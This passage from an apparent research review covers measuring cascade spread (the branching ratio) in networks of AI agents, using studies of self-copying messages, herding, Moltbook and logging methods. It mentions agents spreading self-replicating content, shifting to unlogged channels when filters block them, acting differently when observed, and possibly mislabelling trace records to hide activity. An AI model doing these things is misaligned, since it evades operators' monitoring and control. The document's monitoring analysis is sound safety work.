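Outside these favourable conditions, spread was much weaker. Some models refused to pass on anything that copied itself, even when the content was harmless. Harmful content generally spread less well than benign content. Agents with work to do often forgot to pass the idea on. In the software project, few ideas spread well when the first agent could contact only one other agent. A brief warning in an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the spread, and warned agents sometimes persuaded others to drop the idea.

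The team also built a small imitation of Moltbook, where messages alone did not produce sustained spread. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts but no evidence that any had been very successful. They consider the risk real but currently limited.

A single number can't summarise a network well, because the same agents can have an m near 0 for one message and above 1 for another. Adding a sentence to their instructions can also reverse the result. An estimate from ordinary traffic averages over ordinary messages, so it can't show how the network would respond to an unusually contagious one.

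### Herding without extra traffic

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of runaway, in which early choices make similar later choices more likely. It adapted Music Lab, an experiment published in 2006 in which people chose from 48 unfamiliar songs. Some participants could see how often others had downloaded each song.

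The new experiment used 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent saw the titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, there were 17 separate "worlds":

- In one world, 1,440 agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations.
- In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw how many recommendations each song had received, with the songs in random order.
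- In another eight worlds of 720, the list also put the most recommended songs first.

Comparing worlds shows how much of a song's success came from its appeal and how much from luck. With all 13 models, seeing the counts changed which songs succeeded and made the outcome less predictable. When the list put popular songs first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, again with every model.

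The models generally herded more than the people in Music Lab had. Their average departure from independent choices, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was about nine times the human figure when songs were in random order and four times when popular songs came first. More capable models tended to herd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure when popular songs came first.

Hashemi and colleagues also tested whether groups recovered from bad early choices. They measured how closely each song's popularity matched its appeal to independent choosers in the first and second halves of a run. Among people, the match improved in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the models, it sometimes improved and sometimes worsened, and the average change was close to zero when popular songs came first. The models might still have recovered in a longer run.

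The evidence that the models herd is much stronger than the evidence that they herd more than people do. The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to songs and downloaded them, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. Letting agents assess 12 songs instead of four also weakened the herding.

Such herding could leave almost no trace in a message count. Every agent took one turn regardless of what the others did, so the number of turns could not grow out of control. Early choices also stayed in the displayed totals instead of fading after a few steps, so there was no typical delay between an event and the events it influenced. An operator could have a good estimate of m and still miss that the agents had all made the same bad choice.

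*Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) found a similar effect outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, AI agents taking a timed test left notes for one another on a public wiki, where a list of recent edits was the main way to find pages. An agent's chance of choosing a page was nearly proportional to the page's share of the last 100 edits, and depended much less on how many agents had already written there.

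They reproduced this with a simple model. Each newcomer opens a new page with probability 0.26 and otherwise picks one of the last 100 edits at random and writes on that page. In the model, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. A few pages became crowded because each edit moved a page back to the top of the list of recent edits, which made further edits more likely.

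In this model, agents arrive from outside, and copying affects only where they write. An analyst who treated each page as a cascade would find a few very large cascades, even though no message brought any extra agents to the wiki.

### Cascades in teams of working agents

In *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, Venkatesh and Cui (2026) ran teams of 8 to 512 agents on coding, planning, reasoning and question-answering tasks. They recorded each intermediate result, which they call a claim, and the earlier claims it built on. They defined a cascade as all the claims that descended from one initial claim.

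Their theory treats this as a branching process. Each claim that an agent selects leads to λ new claims on average, so λ plays the role of m. Across more than 1.5 million coordination events, such as handing over a subtask or contradicting a claim, sizes followed a truncated power law:

P(x) ∝ x^(−α) × e^(−x/x_c).

The exponential factor cuts off the largest sizes, as it does in a slightly subcritical branching process. For the total number of events in a cascade, α was 2.22, and the largest cascade had 1,320 events. Venkatesh and Cui argue that the teams operate near criticality and that limits on memory, communication and computing budgets keep cascades finite.

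The argument is weak because it rests on the model and the shape of the size distribution. An exponent above 2 gives a finite average cascade size, whereas the simplest critical branching process has an exponent of 1.5 and an infinite average. Venkatesh and Cui also found that agents preferred to build on claims that had already attracted a lot of activity. As on the wiki, this preference could produce a few very large cascades even if λ were not close to 1. Since the records link each claim to its parents, counting each claim's offspring would be a more direct test.

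The size of the largest cascade grew roughly as N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, so a team 64 times as large had a largest cascade about 34 times as big. This doesn't show that larger teams are closer to instability, because Venkatesh and Cui also gave them more work. The extra work probably produced more cascades, and the largest of many cascades tends to be bigger than the largest of a few. Venkatesh and Cui's calculation from the distribution of cascade sizes predicts an exponent of about 0.82.

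Large cascades were associated with worse results. Teams did best at moderate levels of activity, and 68% of the most intense runs failed. In large cascades, agents kept adding subtasks and objections but combined relatively few of their results. Harder tasks might explain part of this association, since they could cause both long cascades and failure.

### Reply trees on Moltbook

Moltbook is the largest public record of agents replying to one another, and it shows how misleading a single average m can be. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the site's first 3.5 days, which contained 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. If every post and comment counts as an event, 89% of events were replies to another event, so m is 0.89 and the average cascade had about nine events.

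But, as in Eziz's data, posts drew far more direct replies (7.7 on average) than comments did (0.07), and 93.5% of comments received no reply. A typical cascade was therefore one burst of replies to a post, followed by almost nothing. Whether a thread can keep going depends on the average number of replies per comment, and 0.07 is far below the critical level. Doubling it to 0.14 would lengthen the average thread only from 8.3 comments to 9.0.

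*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found the same flat shape over eight months and more than 4 million posts. The study directly tested whether threads grow like critical cascades. In a critical branching process, a thread's depth (its longest chain of replies) and width (the most comments at any one level) should both grow as the square root of the number of comments. On Moltbook, depth grew only as the 0.1 power of the number of comments, and width as the 1.1 power. A thread with ten times as many comments was about 1.3 times as deep, compared with 3.2 times in a critical process.

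The product of depth and width grew roughly in proportion to the number of comments, as it would in a critical process. An analyst who checked only this product could have concluded that Moltbook was critical.

The test leaves out the largest threads. Posts with 100 or more comments make up 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of comments, and the archive may be missing some of those comments. The team also excluded 33,578 posts flooded by spam bots. Those posts held about half of all the comments collected. The result is therefore good evidence about ordinary threads but provides little evidence about the largest ones, where a runaway cascade would show up.

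Reply links also miss some triggering. If one post prompts an agent to write a new post instead of a reply, the record shows the two as unconnected. Holtz found that 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others. Some may be agents copying one another, and others may come from a single operator's script, but the reply links don't show which are which.

### What drove the activity

Much of Moltbook's rise and fall had causes outside the agents' conversations. Weekly active agents peaked at about 124,000 around the launch and later fell by more than a factor of ten. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) traced several sudden changes back to the platform's instructions. By default, an agent's software ran it every 30 minutes to download a checklist from Moltbook and follow it.

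When Moltbook changed its instructions, many agents changed their behaviour at about the same time. In mid-February, new posts jumped to almost 149,000 per day while comments dropped below 10,000. In March, a redesigned checklist halved the number of posts. An analyst who estimated m from daily totals could easily mistake these shared changes for cascades. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply ever received a reply.

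People also drove some of the activity directly. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to estimate how much. Agents that run on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, but their timing becomes irregular when a person tells them to post. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were regular enough to look autonomous, 54.8% were irregular enough to suggest human influence, and the rest were unclear. Four accounts produced 32% of all comments. Li also traced six phenomena that attracted wide attention, such as agents apparently founding a religion, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

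A shutdown of about 44 hours offers a partial check, because owners had to reconnect their agents afterwards. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This supports the idea that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, but it doesn't show who prompted any particular message. An agent might also post irregularly because its software is unreliable or because it only occasionally finds something worth answering.

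If a person told an agent to write a comment, that comment should count as at least partly external input when estimating m, even if the log records it as a reply to another agent. Even the figure of 0.07 replies per comment could therefore be too high if it counts all replies as triggered by agents.

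## Which assumptions hold for AI agent logs

A search of arXiv found no study that applies the MR estimator to logs of AI agents. Eziz estimated branching among agents from how quickly Moltbook threads thin out with depth, and Venkatesh and Cui estimated it from the sizes of cascades, but neither method corrects for missing events. The case for using the MR estimator on agent logs therefore depends on its assumptions, most of which hold only roughly there.

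Other estimates of m depend on similar assumptions. *EVOMAL* (2026), a study of coding agents that save skills to reuse later, estimates a reproduction number (epidemiologists' term for m) for infected skills. It assumes that the conditions for spreading are the same in every round and for every infected skill, and treats systematic departures from its predictions as limits of the model.

### One company's log

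A company can usually log all of its own agents and nobody else's, but the proof behind the MR estimator assumes a sample closer to random.

Suppose two equally large companies run agents that trade with each other. On average, each message triggers 0.5 further messages inside its own company and 0.45 in the other, so the joint network has an m of 0.95 and an average cascade of 20 messages. But each company can trace only the triggers in its own log, so it estimates m at 0.5 and the average cascade at two messages. Of every 100 messages in that log, 50 have a parent there, 45 have a parent at the other company and 5 come from customers. The company would mistake the 45 for external input and so count 50 external messages instead of 5.

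The joint figure of 0.95 is also the largest eigenvalue of the branching ratio matrix, *HawkesRank*'s (2026) term for the table of triggering within and between the companies.

The slow decay shows up in either company's log. Fluctuations in the combined traffic shrink by a factor of 0.95 per step, while differences between the two companies shrink by a factor of 0.5 − 0.45 = 0.05. If triggering follows a Poisson distribution, the slopes in one company's complete log are

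r_k = 0.91 × 0.95^k + 0.09 × 0.05^k.

The second term is negligible after the first step, so the MR estimator gives about 0.95. The estimator works here because any imbalance between the companies disappears almost at once, so each log behaves much like a random half of the network.

The signal is weaker with more companies. Suppose there are ten, and each message triggers on average 0.5 messages in its own company and 0.05 in each of the other nine. The joint m is still 0.95, but less of the variation in each log comes from the shared fluctuations.

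| Complete log of | Slope at lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 5 | Lag 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated company with m = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| One of two linked companies | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| One of ten linked companies | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

For one of ten companies, the first two slopes suggest an m of 0.78, but each later slope is nearly 0.95 times the one before it. An analyst who fitted only the first few lags would underestimate m.

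A company that counts an m of 0.5 in its own log, but finds that each slope is 0.95 times the previous one, has good reason to look outside that log. It can't tell from the log alone what causes the difference. Slowly changing customer demand could produce the same slopes. So could a second company whose agents have an m of 0.95 among themselves, and trigger the first company's agents but are never triggered by them. In that case, the first company's agents would only be following the second company's activity, and restraining them wouldn't shorten the longest cascades.

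Logging a random sample of agents doesn't guarantee a random sample of events. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. It also found much stronger communities than in randomly rewired networks where every agent kept the same number of connections. A sample drawn mostly from one community would reflect changes in that community's activity, so the estimate could be too high or too low for the whole network.

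### Coverage that changes

The estimator works without knowing the sampling fraction, α, only if α is constant. A log that loses more entries when traffic is heavy does not meet this condition. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) uses Moltbook comments collected through an interface that returned at most 100 per post, so its data are least complete for the posts with the most comments. Price and colleagues also warn that they may have missed posts during busy periods.

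Such a cap can remove most of the comments. The largest thread that De Marzo and colleagues later collected, by making repeated requests, had 113,707 comments. A cap of 100 would have kept fewer than one in a thousand of them. The same cap would have removed more than half of all comments in their collection, because most comments are in long threads.

Counting replies in a capped log underestimates m. The MR estimate should fall less, because a log that flattens its peaks still rises and falls with true activity. The worst case is a logger that fails under load, so that a very busy minute looks like a very quiet one. If activity follows a bell curve, the slopes then shrink by a factor of m² per step instead of m. An m of 0.98 would look like 0.96, which cuts the implied average cascade from 50 messages to 25.

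Slow changes in coverage have the opposite effect. De Marzo and colleagues' collection captured essentially all new posts in the first weeks but only about 85% from June. Suppose 500 agents send a total of 10 messages per minute and never trigger one another, and the log is complete for half of the record but holds 85% of messages for the other half. The logged rate drops from 10 to 8.5 per minute, which raises the slopes from zero to about 0.06 at every lag from one minute to several hours. These slopes look like those from a very sparse log of a near-critical network, even though m is 0.

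An operator can check for missing records by comparing the log with an independent total. Moltbook's interface reports the total number of comments on each post even when it doesn't return them all, so researchers can see where their copies are incomplete. For a company's own agents, the model supplier's bill might serve the same purpose.

### Channels nobody logs

Agents may also communicate through channels that their operators didn't think to monitor. In 2026, agents left notes for one another on a public wiki that hadn't been built for them. De Marzo and colleagues could study the episode only because outside researchers and the wiki's operator kept the record. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers had since traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of these cases are small and many lack independent confirmation,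 but the wiki alone shows that an agent operator's list of channels can be incomplete.

The size of the error depends on how the agents divide their traffic. Suppose m is 0.9, and each message has a two-thirds chance of going through a logged chat and a one-third chance of going through an unlogged website, regardless of what triggered it. An operator who counts only the messages in the chat log would estimate m as 0.6 and the average cascade as 2.5 messages, when the true average is 10. The MR estimator still gives 0.9, because the chat log is a random sample of all messages.

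This fails if the split between chat and website traffic changes with circumstances. Agents might turn to the website when the chat is slow or a filter blocks their messages. Chat traffic would then fall just as total traffic rose, and neither method would reliably give the right m. Persistent activity with no apparent trigger in the log could come from an unlogged channel as well as from slow outside input.

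Agents may also behave differently because someone is logging them. Levina and colleagues note that observing wild animals or social systems can affect their behaviour. If agents triggered 0.9 further messages each in private but only 0.6 in a channel they knew an operator was reading, a complete log of that channel would correctly give 0.6. That estimate would be too low for the unobserved traffic, and correcting for missing events wouldn't help because the log has none missing. The error could also go the other way, for instance if agents wrote extra status reports for their overseers.

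### Delays from seconds to days

Four milliseconds is a reasonable guess at how long a spike takes to trigger the next one, but AI agents have no comparable typical delay. In Eziz's data from Moltbook's first week, half of the replies to comments came within 4.55 seconds, and 88% came within 30 seconds. But the slowest tenth of replies took more than 25 seconds in social forums and more than 48 minutes in philosophical ones.

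Replies to posts are spread out even further in time. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate of new comments falls roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, so a ten-hour-old post gets comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. With this pattern, the average delay depends on how long the researcher keeps watching, so no single time step fits every observation period. If counting starts one minute after the post, the average delay is about 14 minutes over an hour, 3.3 hours over a day and 2.8 days over a month.

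On the wiki, a typical agent was active for about two hours, but its pages stayed up for a median of about fifteen days. Later agents could therefore respond to notes from agents that had stopped running long before.

Agents that check their messages on a schedule can add a second peak to the reply delays. Suppose m is 0.9, and 90% of replies come after one minute while the other 10% come after an hour, from agents that check hourly. Over the first half hour of lags, each slope is about 0.83 times the previous minute's, which implies an average cascade of six messages instead of ten. The slopes later rise again, to about 0.28 at a lag of one hour if the log is complete. An operator who fits only lags up to 30 minutes will miss the slow replies and underestimate m.

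A time step chosen to match the typical fast reply can be too short, because slow replies can make the average delay much longer. A step that is too short causes the opposite error, making the estimate of m too high.

Requests from users can also be hard to classify as external or triggered. A user may read an agent's report the next morning and ask the agent to act on its findings. If the operator counts that request as external input, the estimate omits a route by which one report leads to more traffic, but if the operator counts it as triggered, the method has to allow for an overnight delay. Either choice is acceptable, but they give different values of m.

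### Messages with many triggers

The branching model assumes that every event has at most one parent. But an agent's context (the text it reads before writing) may contain hundreds of earlier messages, and several of them together may prompt the reply.

Baumann and Starnini found that an agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had shared it. With 152 contacts, it took about 12 to 18. These shares depend on several earlier ones, so they have no single parent. On the wiki, an agent's wording mostly followed what was already on the page it was editing, but nobody logged what the agent read.

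An operator who counts how many messages each message triggers can overcount when an agent reads several messages before writing one. For example, an agent might wake every half hour, read 40 new messages and write one digest. If the operator treats all 40 as triggers, the digest is counted as 40 triggered messages. Crediting each message with 1/40 of the digest keeps the total at one.

An average offspring count can't be compared with the critical value of 1 if the same change is counted as the offspring of several earlier ones. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) studied networks of language-model agents that could change their answers after reading one another's messages. Across six settings, each change had an average of 1.8 to 3.5 later changes downstream of it. The 3.5 average covers 9,048 changes. If each change had at most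 one parent, they could have at most 9,048 offspring in total, or an average of one each, so some changes must have been counted more than once.

In a separate public dataset, the same paper linked changes into cascades if they came from connected agents within three events of each other. Of 10,178 cascades, 91.8% had one event, and the average size was 1.10, which corresponds to an m of about 0.09. The gap between 0.09 and 3.5 reflects differences in both the data and the counting method. Either number means little to a reader without an explanation of how the operator assigned parents.

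The MR estimator doesn't assign parents, so it avoids this problem. But it assumes that each extra message adds the same expected number of later ones. The digest agent writes one message whether it finds 40 messages or 60, so extra traffic triggers no more messages from it, and the estimate is lower than it would be in quiet periods. Agents that respond only after several contacts have acted have the opposite effect, so an estimate from quiet periods will be too low for busy ones.

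### Changing input and model updates

Traffic among agents follows the habits of the people who use them. Price and colleagues found that 54.8% of Moltbook posts came in the six busiest hours of the day, when the hourly rate was about 3.6 times that of the other hours. Part of this difference may be due to the site's launch. Daily posts grew from 4 to 7,899 in five days, and the day with 7,899 posts contributed 39% of the 12-day dataset, so its busiest hours weigh heavily in the average. Either daily habits or the launch would violate the assumption of steady input and usually make the MR estimate too high.

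Scheduled jobs may be less of a problem if each agent's timer starts at a different moment, because the individual schedules then largely cancel out in the total. Observers had suggested that Moltbook's agents checked in about every four hours, but Eziz found only a very weak rhythm of that length in 63.5 hours of comments. The schedules wouldn't cancel out if a company started all its jobs on the hour, although subtracting the average day would remove the effect of jobs that run at the same times every day.

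Updating the model is harder to correct for, because it happens once and can change m as well as the input. Suppose outside users trigger 10 messages per minute throughout, and an update halfway through the record raises m from 0.3 to 0.5. Total traffic rises from about 14 to 20 messages per minute. In a complete log, the slopes level off near 0.28 at long lags instead of falling to zero, and an exponential curve fitted to those lags gives an m close to 1. Estimating m separately before and after the update gives the right values if each part of the record is long enough.

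An update could also push m above 1 until someone reverses it. Estimating m as the share of messages that other messages triggered can't reveal this, because a share never exceeds 1. In Sornette's simulated records with a temporary m of 1.35, other events triggered 92% of the events in the typical record. An analyst using this method would estimate m at 0.92 and wrongly conclude that the network was stable.

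### Mixed traffic

A single estimate also assumes that all events are of roughly the same kind. Suppose 1% of an agent network's traffic has an m of 1.05 and the other 99% has an m of 0.3. The average is 0.01 × 1.05 + 0.99 × 0.3, or 0.31, which implies that cascades average fewer than two messages. But the 1% is supercritical, and if its messages trigger only messages of the same kind, it grows by an average of 5% per generation while the rest stays steady.

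The table starts with 10 messages of the supercritical kind and 990 ordinary ones per step.

| Generations later | Supercritical messages per step | Share of traffic | Average m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 50 | 115 | 10% | 0.38 |
| 94 | 980 | 50% | 0.67 |
| 133 | 6,580 | 87% | 0.95 |

The supercritical traffic makes up half of all messages before the average reaches 0.7. If each generation takes five seconds, about the typical reply time on Moltbook, it reaches that share in less than eight minutes. By the time the average reaches 0.95, total traffic has grown more than sevenfold, which the operator could probably notice without estimating m. These figures are expected values, and because the supercritical traffic starts with only ten messages, it has roughly a 37% chance of dying out by itself.

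The MR estimator gives more weight than a simple average to the most persistent traffic, but it can't be relied on for supercritical traffic, because its proof requires a stationary record and supercritical traffic keeps growing. Early on, that growth may also be too small to distinguish from noise in a partial log.

An alternative is to measure the growth of each kind of traffic directly, but the estimates are noisy. In one of Sornette's simulated records with a true m of 1.10, three estimates from different stretches of the same supercritical episode gave 1.41, 1.21 and 1.32. All three correctly put m above the critical point of 1, but each was off by more than 0.10, the true value's distance from that point.

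Agent traffic varies by forum and by agent. In Eziz's data, 11% of comments in social forums received a reply, compared with fewer than 2% in technical ones. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, agents that had just changed an answer were especially likely to change again, so a few agents made a disproportionate share of the changes.

The remedy is to estimate m separately for each kind of event. *Modelling Regime Shifts in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets with State-dependent Hawkes Processes* (2026) does this for orders and trades. Each new buy order triggered an average of 0.62 to 0.68 more buy orders, depending on the state of the market. Each purchase triggered an average of 0.40 more purchases in calm conditions and 0.46 under stress. Events mostly triggered others of the same kind, and an overall average is most misleading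 when that happens.

Choosing the kinds in advance is difficult. De Marzo and colleagues found the spam on Moltbook by looking for threads with many duplicate comments or very few authors. An operator could search for repetitive traffic in the same way, but a new kind of contagious message may not be repetitive. Dividing a partial log into many kinds also leaves less data for each, so estimates for the rarest kinds are the least certain.

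### Premises, errors and checks

| Premise | Likely violation | Direction of error | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The log covers one company's agents | Counts too low; MR close if enough lags are fitted | Compare the count with the decay at long lags |
| Constant sampling fraction | The logger drops entries under load | Too low, especially for counts | Compare the log with an independent total |
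| Constant sampling fraction | Coverage drifts over weeks | MR too high | Compare totals over time and split the record |
| Constant sampling fraction | Agents use unlogged channels | Counts too low; MR close only if the hidden share is constant and random | Look for persistent activity without logged triggers |
| Logging doesn't affect the agents | Agents write less when observed | Too low for unobserved traffic | Compare behaviour with and without visible logging |
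| Fixed generation time | Replies take seconds, hours or days | Too low if the fit omits slow replies; too high if steps are too short | Measure reply delays and vary the time step |
| One trigger per event | Agents respond to many messages at once | Counts too high if every trigger gets full credit; quiet-time estimates too low if messages reinforce one another | Divide the credit and test agents with different numbers of messages |
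| Steady input | Working hours, scheduled jobs and model updates | MR usually too high | Log outside requests, subtract the average day and split the record at updates |
| One kind of event | A small share of traffic is supercritical | Far too low for the dangerous share | Estimate m separately for each kind |

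## Logging that makes the branching ratio measurable

Much of the difficulty in estimating the branching ratio, m, comes from not knowing what triggered each event. Neuroscientists can't avoid this problem, because a recorded spike doesn't show which earlier spikes caused it. In a network of AI agents it is avoidable, because ordinary software decides when each agent runs and assembles the text it reads. That software can label each message to show whether an earlier agent message or something outside the network triggered it. The label is stored with the triggered message, so it is available even when the trigger is missing from the log.

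Software engineers already follow requests between programs with a similar method called distributed tracing. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header that travels with each request. It holds an identifier for the whole chain of requests, another for the immediate trigger, and a flag showing whether the sender may have recorded the request. Researchers have built similar records for AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) links each agent decision to the later decisions that use it, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores the cause of each action as the action happens. Triggers inferred afterwards are harder to trust. *AgentTrails* (2026) reconstructs them from chronological logs, but no benchmark with known answers exists to check the results against.

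### Counting the messages that agents trigger

In a steady network, activity is A = h/(1−m), so the share of events started from outside is h/A = 1 − m. All other events have triggers inside the network, which gives

share of events triggered by agents = 1 − h/A = m.

If a network averages A events per step and has branching ratio m, a log that records a random fraction α of events contains on average αmA agent-triggered events per step, out of αA events in total. The agent-triggered share is therefore still m. Without labels showing which events were triggered by agents, an analyst can count only the triggered events whose triggers are also in the log, which gives a share of αm.

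An agent's own earlier message has to count as an agent trigger too. Otherwise an agent stuck in a loop would look like a stream of outside requests.

*Using Routine Surveillance Data to Estimate the Epidemic Potential of Emerging Zoonoses* (Cauchemez, Epperson and colleagues, 2013) derives the same estimate for viruses that people catch from animals. Infections from animals are the external input, and the share of detected patients who caught the virus from another person equals m. This holds whatever fraction of cases doctors detect and however unevenly patients infect others. In simulations where m was 0.5, the estimates stayed between 0.48 and 0.51 as the detection rate varied from 1% to 50%. For 122 cases of Nipah virus in Bangladesh, the method gave 0.51, and detailed contact tracing gave 0.48. Both figures may be too high, because investigators were more likely to find large outbreaks.

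The trigger-share estimate is also precise. In the earlier example with m = 0.9, a week of the 1% log holds about 10,000 messages, so the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.003, compared with about 0.02 for the multistep regression (MR) estimator. Slow outside drive does not bias it either. For the 500 agents that only answer users, every message has an outside trigger, so the estimate is 0.

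It is still an average over all messages, though. Li and colleagues describe a check that can show when this average is misleading. It uses the share of triggered events whose own trigger was also a triggered event. If one m describes the whole network, this share also equals m. To measure it, the software needs a counter that starts at zero for outside causes and rises by one with each further trigger. In Moltbook's first days, the first share was 89% and the second was about 7%, so no single m describes that network.

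The estimate also works only when the branching ratio is below 1. When cholera spread from Haiti to the Dominican Republic in 2010, officials could link only three of the first 59 confirmed cases there to Haiti. The estimate would be 0.95, but Cauchemez and colleagues point out that the method can't distinguish a ratio near 1 from one above it.

### Missing, false and multiple triggers

Labels can go missing when messages pass between systems. tianpan.co's *Distributed Tracing Across Agent Service Boundaries* (2026) points out that the W3C header is designed for one program calling another and waiting for the answer, while agents often communicate asynchronously. Under the W3C rules, software that can't read a header's version should start a new chain. An agent's reply would then look as if it came from outside the network.

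Suppose the 10,000 messages in the weekly log include 8,100 that agents triggered, 900 from outside and 1,000 with no label. If the labels went missing at random, the operator can leave out the unlabelled messages and get m = 8,100/9,000 = 0.90. If they didn't go missing at random, Cauchemez and colleagues recommend calculating both extremes. Treating all 1,000 as external gives 0.81, and treating them all as triggered gives 0.91. The average cascade could therefore be from 5 to 11 messages.

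False labels are worse, because nothing in the log marks them as doubtful. Let e₁ be the chance that an agent-triggered message has an outside label, and e₀ the chance of the opposite mistake. *Estimation of local time-varying reproduction numbers in noisy surveillance data* works out the effect of confusing local and imported disease cases. The same reasoning gives

measured share = (1 − e₁)m + e₀(1 − m).

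Near the critical point, agents trigger almost all messages, so e₁ matters far more than e₀. If m is 0.99, an e₁ of 1% lowers the estimate to 0.98 and halves the implied average cascade from 100 messages to 50. An e₀ of 10%, by itself, raises the estimate only from 0.99 to 0.991. With an e₁ of 1% and no other errors, the estimate for a network exactly at the critical point would be 0.99.

An operator can measure both error rates by checking a random sample of labels by hand, then solve the equation for m. The labels should come from software that the agent can't alter, since an agent could mislabel its messages by mistake or to hide what it is doing. Such protection seems rare. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing and related topics and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering.

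Multiple triggers cause less trouble here, because a digest of 40 messages counts as one triggered message. Messages with both kinds of cause are harder to label. If a timer wakes an agent and the agent then answers another agent's question, the right label depends on whether it would have written anything without the question. The software could label such messages "mixed", and the operator could calculate the branching ratio at both extremes, as with missing labels.

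### Sampling single messages or whole cascades

An operator who can't store every message can sample single messages or whole cascades. Head sampling, a method used in distributed tracing, samples whole cascades. The software decides at the first request whether to record the chain, and later programs follow that decision. The *Sampling* guide for OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing system, gives 5% of chains as an example rate. According to *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), head sampling is the dominant method in practice, so many operators may already have suitable software.

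To log whole cascades, programs must coordinate which messages they record. If each program decides separately for each message, a log that keeps 1% of messages will contain all of a three-message cascade only one time in a million. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) describes a simple solution in which programs calculate the decision from the cascade's identifier, so every program that sees the identifier makes the same decision.

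The table compares the two methods for a network with m = 0.9 that sends a million messages in 100,000 cascades, with Poisson triggering.

| | 1% of single messages | 1% of whole cascades |
|---|---|---|
| Messages logged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Logged messages whose trigger is also logged | 90 | 9,000 |
| m from links within the log | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Lag-one estimate of m | 0.045 | 0.9 |
| m from trigger labels | 0.9 | 0.9 |
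| Standard error with trigger labels | 0.003 | 0.009 |

Logging 1% of cascades in full lets every method work, because the log is then effectively a complete record of a smaller network with the same branching ratio m and 1% of the external input. This assumes that cascades don't affect one another. Logging whole cascades also shows which agents trigger which.

Labelled single messages are better than whole cascades for estimating m alone. Messages from the same cascade carry overlapping information, and a few large cascades can dominate the sample. Whole-cascade sampling needs about ten times as many messages for the same precision at m = 0.9, and about a hundred times as many at m = 0.99.

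Both methods give wrong estimates if the log covers outside requests better than agent messages. Suppose a company keeps all customer requests for billing but only 10% of the messages that agents trigger. If 100 of 1,000 events are external and 900 are triggered, the log contains 100 external events and 90 triggered ones, so m appears to be 0.47 instead of 0.9. Cauchemez and colleagues faced a similar problem in 2012, when US health officials asked doctors to test for a new flu virus in patients who had been near pigs. The team decided it couldn't use that year's data.

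If the log stores each event's sampling rate, the operator can correct for this by weighting each event by 1 divided by its rate. The 90 triggered events then count as 900, and the estimate returns to 0.9. Ertl uses the same weighting and notes that no weight can correct for events that the software never samples.

### Keeping only large or faulty cascades

Some operators instead use tail sampling, in which the software decides whether to keep a chain after it has finished. OpenTelemetry lists errors and long delays as common reasons for keeping one. Selecting chains this way helps operators find faults, but the sample contains too many large cascades because they have more messages that could fail.

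Cauchemez and colleagues calculated the effect for a disease with a reproduction number of 0.7, where doctors detect 1% of cases and every detection leads investigators to the rest of the outbreak. The detected outbreaks average 18.3 cases, while the average for all outbreaks is 3.3. An analyst who treated 18.3 as the true average would estimate m at 0.95.

Suppose agents have m = 0.9, 1% of messages fail at random, and the software keeps only the cascades with at least one failure. The kept cascades average about 60 messages instead of 10, which implies an m of 0.983. Overestimating m is the safer error, but it could make a fairly stable network look close to runaway.

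Other rules may err in the opposite direction. A tail sampler has to hold a cascade in memory until it ends, so a very long one might exceed the available memory or time. If the software then drops the cascade, the operator loses the most important evidence.

The operator can still roughly estimate m from a log of faulty cascades by looking only at the first failed message in each one. If failures are rare and random, these messages are almost a random sample of all messages, and the share that agents triggered (0.86 in the example) is close to m. Cauchemez and colleagues show that an estimate of this kind is always a lower bound. A better solution is to keep a small random sample for estimating m and a separate collection of faulty cascades for debugging.

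### Thinning the log

An operator can check how sensitive an estimate is to sampling by randomly discarding half of the logged messages and recomputing it. Levina and colleagues describe this kind of subsampling as a way to study how a measurement depends on sample size. With m = 0.9, halving a 10% log lowers the lag-one estimate from 0.33 to 0.20, so that estimate depends on how much is missing. The trigger-share and MR estimates should stay about the same, apart from larger chance errors.

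Passing this test is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because random thinning doesn't correct false labels or recover unlogged channels. In the example of the 500 agents that only answer users, the MR estimate would stay near 0.999 however much of the log the operator discarded.

Dividing the log by agent, channel or time of day can reveal a near-critical part of the network that the average hides.

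An operator can also use labels and cascade identifiers together to estimate the sampling fraction, α. In a random sample, the first logged message of a cascade is more likely than other logged messages to have an outside cause, and the gap grows with α. With m = 0.9 and a 1% log, 14% of first logged messages have an outside cause, compared with 10% of all messages. Cauchemez and colleagues recovered the detection rate accurately this way in simulations, provided they knew how unevenly patients infected others. Once the operator knows α, they can estimate h, the external input per step.

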